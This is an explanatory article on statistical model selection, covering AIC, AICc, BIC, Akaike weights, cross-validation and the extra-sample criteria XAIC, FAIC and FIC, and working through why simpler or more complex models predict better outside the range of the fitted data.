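# Model selection criteria and prediction outside the data: when simpler models generalise better

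## How AIC trades fit against complexity

Model selection is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing among several models of the same data. A model is a family of formulas or probability distributions with adjustable parameters. A straight line plus random noise is one model, and a parabola plus random noise is another. Fitting a model means setting its parameters to match the data as closely as possible. The parabola always fits at least as closely as the line, because a line is a parabola whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, so closeness of fit is not enough to choose between them. Information criteria are scores that combine fit with a penalty for complexity. The best known is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in the early 1970s.

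AIC estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data that arise in the same way as the old. Statisticians call such data in-distribution and data from different conditions out-of-distribution. The difference matters whenever people fit a curve in one range and use it to predict in another, as forecasters do when they extend a trend in AI abilities by several years. AIC's usefulness and its limits under new conditions both follow from how Akaike derived its penalty for extra parameters.

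### Likelihood, overfitting and distance from the truth

The likelihood of a parameter setting is the probability that the model gives to the observed data under that setting (or the probability density, for continuous measurements). Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. The particular sequence of tosses has a probability of about 0.0022 if the chance of heads is 0.7, and about 0.0010 if the coin is fair. The probability is highest when the chance of heads is 0.7, so 0.7 is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Statisticians work with the natural logarithm of the likelihood because it turns a product over observations into a sum. The log-likelihood is 0.82 higher for the estimate of 0.7 than for a fair coin.

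But the coin may well be fair, in which case the 0.82 comes from fitting chance. This is overfitting, in which parameters adapt to accidents of the sample that the next sample will not repeat. A polynomial with twelve coefficients can pass exactly through any twelve points at different inputs, noise included, and it usually predicts a thirteenth very badly. Schwarz (1978) pointed out in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* that maximum likelihood always leads to the largest model on offer, so it cannot be the right way to choose a model's size.

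A better yardstick needs some notion of how far a model lies from the truth. Akaike took the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Write f for the true distribution of the data and g for the model's. The divergence is

KL(f, g) = E[log f(x)] − E[log g(x)],

where E denotes the average over data x from the true distribution. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, describe it as the information lost when g stands in for f. Nobody knows f, which looks fatal. However, the first term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels from any comparison. Only the second term matters, and that is the average log-likelihood the model would earn on fresh data.

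If the coin is fair, a model that sets the chance of heads to 0.7 loses an average of 0.087 log units per toss relative to one that sets it to 0.5, or 0.87 over ten new tosses. This is slightly more than the 0.82 it gained on the tosses used to fit it.

### Where the charge of one log unit comes from

Akaike's derivation generalises the coin example. It starts with two independent samples of the same size from the same distribution. The model is fitted to the first and scored on the second, and the target is the average score over all the samples that might have been drawn. In practice the analyst has only the first sample, and the log-likelihood there overestimates this target. *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (2025) attributes the bias to using the same data both to estimate the parameters and to evaluate the result.

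We can work out how much a model's fit to the first sample overstates its fit to new data by comparing two settings of its k parameters. The fitted setting maximises the likelihood of the first sample, and the ideal setting brings the model as close to the truth as possible.

1. On the first sample the fitted setting must score at least as well as the ideal one. In a large sample the log-likelihood near its peak has roughly the shape of a parabola, and the margin is half of a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom (the sum of k squared standard normal variables). Such a variable averages k, so the margin averages k/2.
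2. On the second sample the ideal setting is the best one on average. The fitted setting misses it by its estimation error, and the same parabola gives the price of the miss: again k/2 on average.
3. The ideal setting owes nothing to either sample, so on average it scores equally on both.

The log-likelihood on the first sample therefore exceeds that on the second by k/2 + k/2 = k, or about one unit per parameter. In the simplest case, where the only parameter is the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, estimating it gains exactly half a unit on the first sample and loses half a unit on the second, whatever the sample size. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) derives the same bias for regular models in general, and connects the penalty with the curvature of the divergence around the truth.

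Subtracting k from the maximised log-likelihood removes the bias. Akaike then multiplied by −2, for what Burnham and Anderson call historical reasons, which gives

AIC = −2 log L + 2k,

with L the maximised likelihood. Lower is better. The fair coin, with no free parameter, has an AIC of 13.9, and the coin with a fitted chance of heads has 14.2. Seven heads in ten do not pay for a parameter.

When the model is a curve with normally distributed errors, the formula becomes, up to a constant that is the same for all candidates,

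AIC = n log(RSS/n) + 2k,

where n is the number of observations and RSS is the residual sum of squares, that is, the squared distances between the data and the curve, added up. Here k must include the variance of the noise, which the analyst also estimates from the data. A straight line has k = 3.

The derivation rests on several assumptions, some safer than others. The central one is that the second sample comes from the same distribution as the first. For a curve, this means only that new outcomes are observed at the same inputs. *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues, 2026) explains this using the in-sample error, which is the error on new outcomes at exactly the old inputs. The squared error on the training data understates the in-sample error, on average, by (2/n) times the sum of the covariances between each observation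 and its own fitted value. A flexible curve bends toward each noisy point, so its covariances are large. For a least-squares curve that is linear in p coefficients, they add up to p times the noise variance, which is another form of AIC's penalty per parameter. The sum involves only the old inputs, so later statisticians had to build separate versions of AIC for changed inputs.

The observations must also be independent, or the model must describe their dependence. Fifty readings that mostly repeat one another contain far less information than fifty independent ones, so a likelihood that assumes independence will overstate the gain from every parameter. The parabola in steps 1 and 2 is a good approximation only when the sample is large relative to k and the likelihood has one well-defined peak. It fails for models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same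 distribution.

The bias that AIC corrects equals k, the number of parameters, when the model can reproduce the true distribution. For a misspecified model, which cannot reproduce it at any parameter values, the statistician Kei Takeuchi derived a different correction in 1976. His correction is the trace of a product of two matrices that measure the information in the data in different ways. Burnham and Anderson treat k as a simple approximation to Takeuchi's term, since the two are often close for good models and the trace takes a large sample to estimate. The candidate set therefore need not contain the true model, but the penalty of k is most reliable when some candidate is close to it.

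Finally, AIC depends on how the analyst chooses and compares models. Its penalty accounts for fitting parameters within each model, but not for a long search across models. Burnham and Anderson mention applications in which people fitted more than a million models to between 60 and 200 observations, which they do not consider reasonable. All candidate models must also be fitted to the same observations, with the outcome on the same scale. Without a correction, the AIC of a model for an outcome is not comparable with the AIC of a model for that outcome's logarithm.

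### Small samples, BIC and Akaike weights

In small samples one log unit per parameter is too cheap. *An investigation into in‐sample and out‐of‐sample model selection for nonstationary autoregressive models* credits Hurvich and Tsai with documenting the result, a tendency of AIC to pick time-series models more complex than the true one. The usual remedy is the corrected criterion

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1).

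AICc adds a term to AIC that shrinks as the sample size n grows and becomes very large as the number of parameters k approaches n. Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc unless there are more than about 40 observations per parameter in the largest candidate model, and they blame much of AIC's reputation for overfitting on people who skipped the correction. The formula for the extra term was derived for linear models with normal errors, so it is an approximation for other models.

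The main rival is the Bayesian information criterion, which Schwarz proposed:

BIC = −2 log L + k log n.

BIC has a similar formula to AIC but comes from a different problem. Schwarz gave each candidate model a prior probability of being the true one, put a prior distribution on its parameters, and computed which model is most probable given the data. This requires averaging the likelihood over all the parameter settings the prior allows, whereas AIC uses only its peak. As data accumulate, the likelihood concentrates on a region whose width in each direction shrinks like 1/√n, so for a model with k free parameters, the share of the prior that remains relevant is proportional to n^(−k/2). The logarithm of that share is −(k/2) log n plus a constant. Apart from the peak log-likelihood, all the other terms stay bounded as n grows, including those that depend on the choice of prior, so Schwarz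 dropped them. With 8 or more observations, log n exceeds 2 and BIC penalises each parameter more than AIC does.

Neither score means anything by itself. Burnham and Anderson have seen AIC values from −600 to 340,000, and only differences between candidates on the same data carry information. A difference of 10 counts the same between 280,000 and 280,010 as between 20 and 30. Their rules of thumb give substantial support to models within 2 of the best, considerably less to those 4 to 7 away, and essentially none beyond 10. Akaike weights turn the differences into shares. With Δ the distance from a model's AIC to the lowest AIC in the set,

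weight = exp(−Δ/2) / (sum of exp(−Δ/2) over all candidates).

*AIC model selection using Akaike weights* (Wagenmakers and Farrell, 2004) works through an invented case with five models of how people sort objects into categories. A1 and A2 are versions of one theory, and B1 and B2 are versions of another. A2 and B2 each have an extra parameter for attention. The last column shows the same formula applied to BIC, with 240 observations.

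| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | Akaike weight | Weight from BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | −100 | 204 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| A2 | 3 | −98 | 202 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| B1 | 3 | −100 | 206 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| B2 | 4 | −99 | 206 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| C | 4 | −103 | 214 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

AIC ranks A2 first and BIC ranks A1 first, so the conclusion about the attention parameter depends on the criterion. Both criteria favour theory A, whose two versions together hold 83% of the weight under AIC and 95% under BIC. A ranking alone would not show this. The weights always add up to 1 over the models in the set, even if all the models are bad, so they only show how the models compare with each other. For Burnham and Anderson, interpreting a weight as the probability that a model is the best is a heuristic, and this probability is also relative to the set.

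### Leaving out one observation at a time

Like AIC, cross-validation estimates how well a model will predict new data, but it uses fewer formulas. The analyst fits the model on part of the data, scores it on the rest, and repeats this over different splits. The leave-one-out version holds back a single observation in each split, so a sample of 12 needs 12 fits, each using 11 points to predict the one left out.

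In large samples with independent observations, leave-one-out cross-validation and AIC tend to rank models alike. Least-squares fitting shows why. Removing a point from the fit multiplies its residual by 1/(1 − h), where h, the point's leverage, measures how strongly the fitted value at that point depends on the point's own outcome. The leverages add up to p, the number of coefficients. If all n points have the same leverage, p/n, the mean squared leave-one-out error is RSS/n divided by (1 − p/n)². Multiplying the logarithm of this error by n gives n log(RSS/n) plus approximately 2p. This is the AIC formula without the penalty for estimating the noise variance, which is the same for every model.

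Bayesian analysts use a version called ELPD-LOO, the expected log pointwise predictive density by leave-one-out:

ELPD-LOO = sum over i of log p(yᵢ | all observations except yᵢ).

Each term is the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to one observation when fitted to the others. A Bayesian fit produces a distribution of plausible parameter settings, called the posterior. The prediction averages over the posterior, so uncertainty about the parameters spreads the prediction out and lowers the score where appropriate. Higher scores are better, and multiplying by −2 puts the score on the scale of AIC. The score doesn't use an explicit parameter count, which helps with models where it is unclear what to count. Refitting n times can be slow, so software usually fits the model once and reweights the result to approximate leaving out each observation. It also reports a diagnostic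 that shows when one observation has too much influence for the reweighting to work.

Ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation estimates in-distribution performance, as AIC does, because the observation left out comes from the same sample as the others. Testing a model under new conditions requires holding out all the data from some conditions.

### Prediction, or the smallest true model

AIC is meant to select the model that will predict best at the current sample size, while BIC is meant to select the smallest model that is as close to the truth as any in the set. Adding a parameter whose true value is zero shows the difference.

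The useless parameter will still improve the fit slightly, raising the log-likelihood by half of a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. AIC keeps the parameter when this gain exceeds one log unit, or equivalently when the chi-squared variable exceeds 2. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) gives the probability of this as 0.157. The probability does not depend on the sample size. With ten independent useless parameters, the chance of keeping at least one is about 82%. The conventional 5% significance test is stricter, requiring a gain of 1.92 log units, because it puts the burden of proof on the extra parameter, as Lancaster University's *Relationship between LRT and AIC* explains. Under BIC, the threshold rises with the sample size, so the chance of keeping one useless parameter is about 3% at 100 observations and under 1% at 1,000.

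*Model Selection versus Model Averaging in Dose Finding Studies* (Schorning, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2015) compared AIC and BIC by simulation, using two models of the response to a drug, the larger of which has an additional exponent. The simulated samples grew from 150 patients to 150,000. When the smaller model was true, AIC's rate of choosing the larger one settled at 15.7%, while BIC's went to zero. When the larger model was true, both criteria eventually chose it, but AIC needed fewer patients.

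*Is UWLS Really Better for Medical Research?* finds a similar trade-off in simulated meta-analyses, each pooling estimates from several studies. When all studies shared one true effect, the simplest of four possibilities, AIC identified the right model 81% of the time with 100 estimates and 80% with 5,000, while BIC improved from 96% to 99.6%. When the true effect varied from study to study, AIC was right more often over a wide range of sample sizes, for example 71% of the time against BIC's 58% with 500 estimates. BIC matched AIC, at about 96%, only with 5,000 estimates.

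AIC's 16% chance of admitting a useless parameter is a defect for anyone who wants to know which parameters are real. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026), which studies factor analysis, attributes the problem to a penalty that stays constant while the chance gains from superfluous parameters keep fluctuating. A penalty that grows like log n eventually exceeds those gains. For prediction the harm is small. When AIC admits a useless parameter in a large sample, the parameter's fitted value lowers the log-likelihood of an entire fresh sample by about 1.8 on average, which for 1,000 observations is 0.002 per observation. This result applies to fresh samples of the same kind, but a coefficient that is nearly harmless at the old inputs can make predictions much worse at new ones.

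Schwarz argued that Akaike's criterion cannot be asymptotically optimal under his assumptions, which include a fixed penalty for picking the wrong model, however well that model predicts (he notes that a penalty between two fixed positive bounds gives the same result). Someone who cares only about forecasts has no reason to accept a penalty like that. Burnham and Anderson argue that in biology, medicine and the social sciences, effects taper off from large to tiny and hardly any are exactly zero, so there is no small true model to find, and BIC tends to leave out useful effects at realistic sample sizes. They also show that AIC follows from Bayesian reasoning if each model's prior probability depends on its number of parameters and the sample size. The dispute is therefore about whether a small true model exists and whether the goal is to find it or to predict, and has little to do with being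 a Bayesian.

Even so, AIC is not the best criterion for prediction in every setting. Soltani and colleagues fitted formulas to 100 noisy points from each of seven known functions and tested the selected formulas on 10,000 further points from the same intervals. BIC generally chose formulas with lower test error than AIC or AICc did, and a criterion that also penalises the length of the formula did better still. However, their set-up favoured strong penalties, because each pool consisted of a compact true formula and 100 overfitted variants, all of which fitted the training data better than the true formula did.

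### Twelve points and two curves

Real choices often involve far less data than the large-sample theory supposes. Take 12 measurements with normally distributed errors, and suppose the candidates are a line, with two coefficients, and a parabola, with three. Adding the noise variance gives k = 3 for the line and k = 4 for the parabola. The parabola has the lower score if

12 log(RSS of parabola / RSS of line) + (difference in charges) < 0.

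The AIC penalty is 2 higher for the parabola than for the line, so the parabola has the lower AIC only if its residual sum of squares is less than exp(−2/12) = 0.846 times the line's, a reduction of about 15%. Under BIC, the third coefficient adds log 12 = 2.48 to the penalty. The AICc penalty is 9.00 for the line and 13.71 for the parabola, a difference of 4.71, which is more than twice the difference under AIC.

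| Criterion | Charge for the third coefficient | Cut in RSS the parabola needs | Chance that a useless third coefficient passes | Parabola's weight if it halves the RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2.00 | 15% | 23% | 0.96 |
| BIC | 2.48 | 19% | 18% | 0.95 |
| AICc | 4.71 | 32% | 7% | 0.86 |

The fourth column shows that the 16% figure is a poor guide at this sample size. With a dozen points, AIC accepts a useless coefficient 23% of the time. BIC has a reputation for severity but is barely stricter here, because the logarithm of 12 is not much more than 2. AICc is the strictest of the three. Its threshold also depends on counting the noise variance as a parameter. Leaving the variance out would lower the reduction in the residual sum of squares required of the parabola to only 26%, though the thresholds for AIC and BIC would not change.

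When a curve fitted to twelve points halves the residual sum of squares of a straight line, AICc favours the curve by about six to one, with weights of 0.86 for the curve and 0.14 for the line. The line is still a plausible model, even though the curve looks clearly better on a plot. If the two models' predictions diverge beyond the twelfth point, an analyst who discards the line leaves out most of the uncertainty in the forecast.

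### Kinds of shift

All these scores apply to a repeat of the same conditions. To distinguish the ways conditions can change, we can write the distribution of the data as p(x) times p(y | x), where p(x) is how often each input x occurs and p(y | x) is how likely each outcome y is for that input. For example, Schorning and colleagues use a trial of a lung disease drug in which patients received a placebo or 12.5, 25, 50 or 100 mg.

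Covariate shift is a change only in p(x), the distribution of inputs. For example, most doctors might prescribe 12.5 mg after the trial, while the response to each dose stays the same. A curve with the wrong shape may fit well on average across the five dose levels but still be inaccurate at 12.5 mg, which now matters most. Records of the new inputs alone are enough to detect this kind of shift.

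A changed relation is a change in p(y | x), as when the same 50 mg dose has a different effect in patients with another illness. Neither the old data nor the new inputs contain information about such a change, so only new outcomes can reveal it. A complexity penalty of any size, fitted to the old relation, does not protect against it.

Extrapolation is prediction at inputs outside the range of the fitted data, such as predicting the effect of a 200 mg dose from a trial of doses between 0 and 100 mg. If the true response follows one unchanging curve, extrapolation is an extreme covariate shift. The trial has no data above 100 mg, so we cannot check from its data whether the same curve continues there. Two curves that agree closely from 0 to 100 mg can have nearly equal AIC values and still predict quite different effects at 200 mg.

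## Why new inputs change the price of complexity

AIC scores a regression curve at the old inputs, so its penalty is 2k for any new input. After a drug trial with doses up to 100 mg, the penalty is the same for predicting the effect of 50 mg as for 200 mg. In *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ*, Van Ommen (2014) replaced half of this penalty with a term that depends on the new inputs. The correction is easy to compute for linear models, whose predictions are weighted sums of terms such as 1, x and x². It can be very large far from the data, and it doesn't always lead to a better choice of model.

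### From 2k to k + κ

Half of AIC's penalty of 2k corrects for the coefficients' fit to noise in the training data. The other half accounts for the loss that errors in the estimated coefficients cause on new data, and only this loss depends on where the new inputs lie. A small error in a line's slope barely changes predictions near the middle of the training data but changes them a lot far from it.

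For a linear model with known noise variance σ², the loss has an exact formula. Let X be the table of training inputs, with a row for each of the n observations and a column for each term, and let X′ be the same table for n′ new inputs. Then

κ = (n/n′) trace[X′ᵀX′(XᵀX)⁻¹],

and the corrected criterion is

XAIC = −2 log L + k + κ.

The matrix σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹ contains the variances and covariances of the fitted coefficients, and the rest of the formula converts them into the variance of the predictions. The prediction for a single new input has variance σ²κ/n. If the new inputs are the same as the old ones, κ equals k and XAIC reduces to AIC.

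When the noise variance is unknown, both k and κ increase by one. The small-sample version, XAICc, then multiplies k + κ by n/(n − k − 1), the same factor AICc applies to 2k.

XAIC (extra-sample AIC) requires the new inputs, or at least their distribution, over which the analyst can average κ. Focused AIC (FAIC) is the special case of a single new input. It can select a line for one prediction and a parabola for another from the same data, so the prediction curve may jump where the selected model changes. Van Ommen suggests averaging with Akaike weights if the jumps are a problem.

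The derivation assumes that the model contains the true relation between input and outcome, and that the ideal coefficients fit the new data as well as the old, on average. If the model is correct, the second assumption holds whenever the noise has the same distribution at every input. The derivation of AIC's penalty also assumes a correct model, but that assumption matters much more when the new inputs are far from the old ones.

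In *Some Comments on C P*, Mallows (1973) extended his criterion Cp, a relative of AIC for least squares, to regions other than the one where the data lie. The variance term in that extension is the trace in κ, up to scale.

### A line and a parabola far from the data

This example uses a large training sample with standard normal inputs and known noise variance. The calculation is easiest in a basis that is orthonormal on the training inputs. In such a basis, each of the model's terms has an average square of 1 over the training inputs, and the product of any two different terms averages 0. For standard normal inputs, the first three terms are 1, x and (x² − 1)/√2. At a single new input, κ is the sum of the squares of the model's terms evaluated there.

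At x = 4 the line has κ = 1 + 16 = 17. The parabola adds 15²/2 = 112.5, for a total of 129.5. It also has one more parameter, so its FAIC penalty is 113.5 larger than the line's, while its AIC penalty is 2 larger. The last two columns of the table give the standard error of each model's prediction for 100 observations and a noise variance of 0.1.

| New input x | κ, line | κ, parabola | Extra penalty for the squared term | Standard error, line | Standard error, parabola |
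|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 5 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 10 | 42 | 33 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 17 | 129.5 | 113.5 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The extra penalty averages 2 over the training inputs, as in AIC. It is below 2 for the 88% of inputs within 1.55 standard deviations of the mean, and the other 12% raise the average. Far from the data, the variance of a polynomial's prediction grows like x raised to twice the polynomial's degree. A cubic term would add another 451 to κ at x = 4.

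With 100 observations and unknown noise variance, AICc selects the parabola if it reduces the residual sum of squares by at least about 2%. At x = 4, the small-sample version of FAIC requires a reduction of about 70%.

### New inputs from the old distribution

New inputs rarely match the old ones, even without a covariate shift. Van Ommen shows that when the new input comes from the same distribution as the training inputs, κ is larger than k on average, except in a trivial one-parameter case. The gap widens as the model gains terms, so AIC is biased towards larger models.

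Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, prove that for least squares the expected error at fresh inputs is never smaller than at the old ones. Both the bias and the variance of the predictions can only rise. For p normally distributed input variables, the increase in variance is

(σ²p/n) × (p + 1)/(n − p − 1).

With 100 observations, the variance at new inputs is 4% higher than at the old inputs for a model with 3 variables, and 104% higher for one with 50. The correction is negligible for a line or a parabola fitted to 100 points, but not for a model with half as many coefficients as observations. The bias in AIC also disappears as the sample grows. The abstract of the 2014 paper says that ignoring new inputs leads to overly complex models, whereas the thesis version, in van Ommen's *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (2015), says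 only that it sometimes can.

### The simulations

Van Ommen compared the criteria on simulated data. In the first experiments, each sample had 100 standard normal inputs and noise with variance 0.1, and the candidates were polynomials of degree 0 to 6. The true function was x + 2 in one experiment and the absolute value of x in the other. Van Ommen applied XAIC twice, once for new inputs drawn from the training distribution and once for new inputs with a variance of 4.

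The comparison also included the focused information criterion (FIC), which Claeskens and Hjort (2026) review in *Focused Information Criteria*. FIC estimates the likely error in each model's estimate of one chosen quantity, counting both bias and variance. Here that quantity was the prediction at a single input. The table shows the average degree selected over 100 samples, using small-sample versions of AIC, XAIC and FAIC.

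| Criterion | True function x + 2 | True function: absolute value of x |
|---|---|---|
| AICc | 1.33 | 5.38 |
| BIC | 1.02 | 4.70 |
| XAICc, new inputs with variance 1 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| XAICc, new inputs with variance 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| FAICc at x = 0 | 1.94 | 5.56 |
| FAICc at x = 4 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| FIC at x = 0 | 1.66 | 4.29 |
| FIC at x = 4 | 2.12 | 4.35 |

When the true function was a line, FAIC selected unnecessary terms near x = 0 and predicted worse than AIC there. At x = 4, FAIC always selected the line. Averaged over the training distribution, its squared error was one-twentieth of AIC's, presumably because AIC occasionally selects a high-degree polynomial that makes huge errors in the tails.

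The results for the absolute value are harder to interpret, because no polynomial matches it. At x = 4, FAIC's average degree of 0.54 means that it selected a constant in at least 46 of the 100 samples. Such a constant predicts about 0.8, while the true value is 4. Van Ommen nevertheless reports that FAIC performed well at all inputs, which reflects how bad the alternatives were. For example, the parabola that fits best under the training distribution predicts about 6.8 at x = 4.

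A further set of experiments used six input variables, and every subset of them was a candidate model. One variable had a coefficient of 1, four had coefficients between 0.001 and 0.1, and the last had no effect. The new inputs were always standard normal. The training inputs came from the same distribution, from a uniform one, or from an equal mixture of a narrow and a wide normal distribution, all three with the same mean and covariance. The table gives the squared error multiplied by 1,000, averaged over 50 repeats.

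| Criterion | Normal, n = 60 | Uniform, n = 60 | Mixture, n = 60 | Normal, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICc | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.6 | 7.0 |
| BIC | 11.3 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 7.3 |
| XAICc | 11.9 | 12.3 | 14.4 | 7.0 |
| FAICc | 12.3 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 7.7 |
| FIC | 19.6 | 18.9 | 24.1 | 11.1 |

BIC performed best with 60 normal inputs and XAIC with uniform inputs, though XAIC's margin was too small to mean much after 50 repeats. FAIC performed best on the mixture, where some new inputs had many training points nearby and others had few. With 100 observations, XAIC no longer had an advantage over AIC, and FAIC did worse than both.

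Averaging the models mattered more than the choice of criterion. Van Ommen also tested weighted-average versions of AIC, BIC, XAIC and FAIC, along with Bayesian model averaging. In each of the four settings, the worst averaging method had a lower error than the best method that selected a single model. These results are not strong evidence for a large distance penalty, because the experiments involved only mild shifts and the one dramatic gain came when the true function was a straight line.

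### When one term is at stake

Estimation error and the error from leaving out a real term both grow with distance from the data. When two models differ by one term, the two errors grow at exactly the same rate. The case for FAIC, that distant predictions call for simpler models, is based only on the growth in estimation error.

Suppose the larger model is correct and its additional term is h(x), with true coefficient β. In the orthonormal basis, adding h(x) leaves the other fitted coefficients unchanged, and each fitted coefficient has variance σ²/n. Let S(x) be the sum of the squares of the shared terms at x. The expected squared difference between the prediction and the true curve is then

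smaller model: (σ²/n) S(x) + β² h(x)²

larger model: (σ²/n) S(x) + (σ²/n) h(x)².

The smaller model's error includes the missing amount βh(x). The larger model's includes the error in estimating β, multiplied by h(x). Subtracting the second line from the first gives the benefit of the additional term:

h(x)² (β² − σ²/n).

The sign of this expression doesn't depend on x. Wherever the term is nonzero, including it improves the prediction if β² exceeds σ²/n and worsens it if β² is below σ²/n. In the example with standard normal inputs, moving from x = 0 to x = 4 multiplies the benefit or harm by 225 without changing which model is better.

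Because β is unknown, the analyst must estimate the benefit. The square of the fitted coefficient overestimates β² by σ²/n on average. After this correction, the estimated benefit is positive when the fitted coefficient is more than √2 standard errors from zero, whatever x is. This is also AIC's rule when the noise variance is known. Claeskens and Hjort obtain the same result in large samples for a wide class of models. When two models differ by one parameter, the choice of quantity to estimate does not affect which model is preferred, and FIC agrees with AIC. Mallows found the same √2 threshold for Cp when the terms are orthogonal.

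FAIC's threshold, in contrast, is the square root of 1 + h(x)², or 10.7 standard errors at x = 4. To see why, let τ = nβ²/σ², which is the squared number of standard errors between β and zero. On average, the larger model's FAIC minus the smaller model's is

h(x)² − τ,

while the actual difference in their expected errors, on the same scale, is

h(x)² − τ h(x)².

FAIC multiplies the estimation error by h(x)² but doesn't apply the same factor to the error from omitting the term. The training residuals reflect the missing term's average squared effect over the training inputs, but at x = 4 its squared effect is 112.5 times larger. Van Ommen acknowledges that FAIC uses a global estimate of bias. The theorem behind FAIC is still correct, but it guarantees an unbiased score only for a model that contains the truth, which the smaller model doesn't if β is nonzero. The same objection applies to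 XAIC when the new inputs are widely spread. When their variance is 4, the extra penalty for the squared term is 21.5.

FAIC's choice can greatly increase the prediction error. Let σ²/n be 0.001, as in the simulations, and suppose the true coefficient of the squared term is 5 standard errors from zero. At x = 4, the parabola has an expected squared error of 0.13 and the line has 2.83. FAIC will almost never select the parabola, because it would need a fitted coefficient of 10.7 standard errors, which is nearly impossible here. Its predictions therefore have about 22 times the squared error of the better model. Close to the centre, where h(x)² is below 1, FAIC penalises the extra term slightly too little, which is consistent with it selecting unnecessary terms at x = 0 in the first experiment.

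A stricter threshold does help if the term is useless. AIC admits a useless term 16% of the time, and at x = 4 this raises the average squared error from 0.017 to 0.081. But the distance to the new input is a poor reason for a stricter threshold, because it magnifies the error from wrongly dropping a term just as much. Evidence that most candidate terms are close to zero would be a better reason, and it would justify a stricter threshold at every input.

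Mallows calculated how much a selection rule can increase the expected squared error compared with always including the term. With a threshold of √2 standard errors, the term's contribution to the error is at worst 1.65 times as large, when the true coefficient is 1.88 standard errors from zero. A conventional 5% test can make it 2.46 times as large. The same calculation for FAIC's threshold at x = 4 gives a factor of about 79. No threshold can reduce the error by more than the term contributes when it is always included.

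Rosset and Tibshirani's criterion RCp adds to Cp the extra variance from fresh inputs. In their simulations, it did very well when the true relation was linear but very poorly when it was not, because it omits the extra bias. A version that estimates the noise variance from each model's own residuals did well in both cases. Lack of fit inflates that estimate, so a model with the wrong shape receives a larger penalty.

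### Where the one-term result breaks down

The result depends on there being only one additional term. With two or more, their effects can reinforce each other at one input and cancel at another. For example, suppose the training inputs and noise are the same, but the true curve is a cubic whose squared and cubed terms have coefficients of 0.08 and 0.04 in the orthonormal basis. At x = 4 the two terms add up to 1.70, so omitting them adds 2.88 to the line's squared error, whereas estimating them adds only 0.56 to the cubic's. At x = −4 the terms almost exactly cancel, so omitting them adds practically nothing to the line's error, while estimating them still adds 0.56 to the cubic's. The cubic therefore predicts better at x = 4 and the line at x = −4, even though both inputs are equally far from the data.

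Claeskens and Hjort compared 32 models of the risk of serious eye disease, using data from 691 people with type 1 diabetes. AIC selected pulse rate and protein in the urine as the optional predictors for everyone. FIC selected the same two for male patients with protein in the urine, a high body mass index and a high pulse rate. For otherwise similar patients without protein in the urine, it selected only one predictor, either body mass index or a measure of blood sugar, depending on whether they had swelling in the retina. Claeskens and Hjort also show that when several terms are being considered in linear regression, using AIC corresponds to selecting a model for prediction at all the training inputs, weighted equally.

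Although FIC, unlike FAIC, estimates the bias at the new input, it had the largest errors of all the criteria in every six-variable experiment. In the polynomial experiment where the true function was linear, it chose higher degrees at x = 4 than at x = 0. Van Ommen attributes this to FIC estimating bias by comparing each model's prediction with that of the largest model. At x = 4, the prediction of a polynomial of degree 6 has a standard error of about 2.1 by the large-sample formula, so the comparison is mostly noise. Estimating bias far from the data is correct in principle but hard to do with a flexible reference model.

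The result also depends on measuring error by its square. Böhnstedt, Putter and colleagues (2019), in *Shifting attention to old age*, studied whether death rates rise more slowly at very old ages, which they tested with a single additional parameter. How large this parameter had to be to be worth including depended on the quantity they wanted to estimate under absolute error, but not under squared error. In ordinary regression the effect is modest. Under absolute error, the true coefficient must exceed 1 standard error where the additional term contributes little to the total error, and about 0.80 standard errors where it dominates. Far from the data, absolute error therefore favours the larger model slightly more than squared error does.

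Finally, the larger model must be correct at the new input as well as at the old ones. If the true curve bends again beyond the data, the larger model is also wrong there, and its error can exceed the smaller model's even when β² is well above σ²/n. One response is importance weighting, which gives more weight to training points that resemble the new inputs. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) explain in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* that this can help a misspecified model but increases variance.

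## When every candidate model is wrong outside the data

XAIC and its term κ deal with estimation error, which shrinks as observations accumulate. A model with the wrong shape also has an error that more data does not remove. This error may be too small to matter inside the range of the data, but outside that range it can be larger than any other source of error.

### A saturating curve seen only at its start

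Suppose the true relation is x/(1 + x), which rises quickly, then levels off towards 1. The analyst has unlimited data spread evenly over inputs from 0 to 1, so the fitted coefficients have no estimation error. The line with the smallest mean squared error is 0.069 + 0.477x, and the corresponding quadratic is 0.014 + 0.804x − 0.327x². The quadratic's error is about 33 times smaller than the line's (0.0000186 against 0.000614), so AIC picks the quadratic.

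| Input x | Truth | Line | Quadratic | (2/3)(1 − 4⁻ˣ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.02 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 | −0.52 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 4.84 | −24.69 | 0.67 |

The quadratic peaks at x = 1.23 and turns negative just before x = 2.5. It stays closer to the truth than the line until about x = 2, where both miss by 0.35 in opposite directions. Beyond that the line, the simpler model, is closer, but it still predicts poorly, giving 1.50 for a quantity that never reaches 1.

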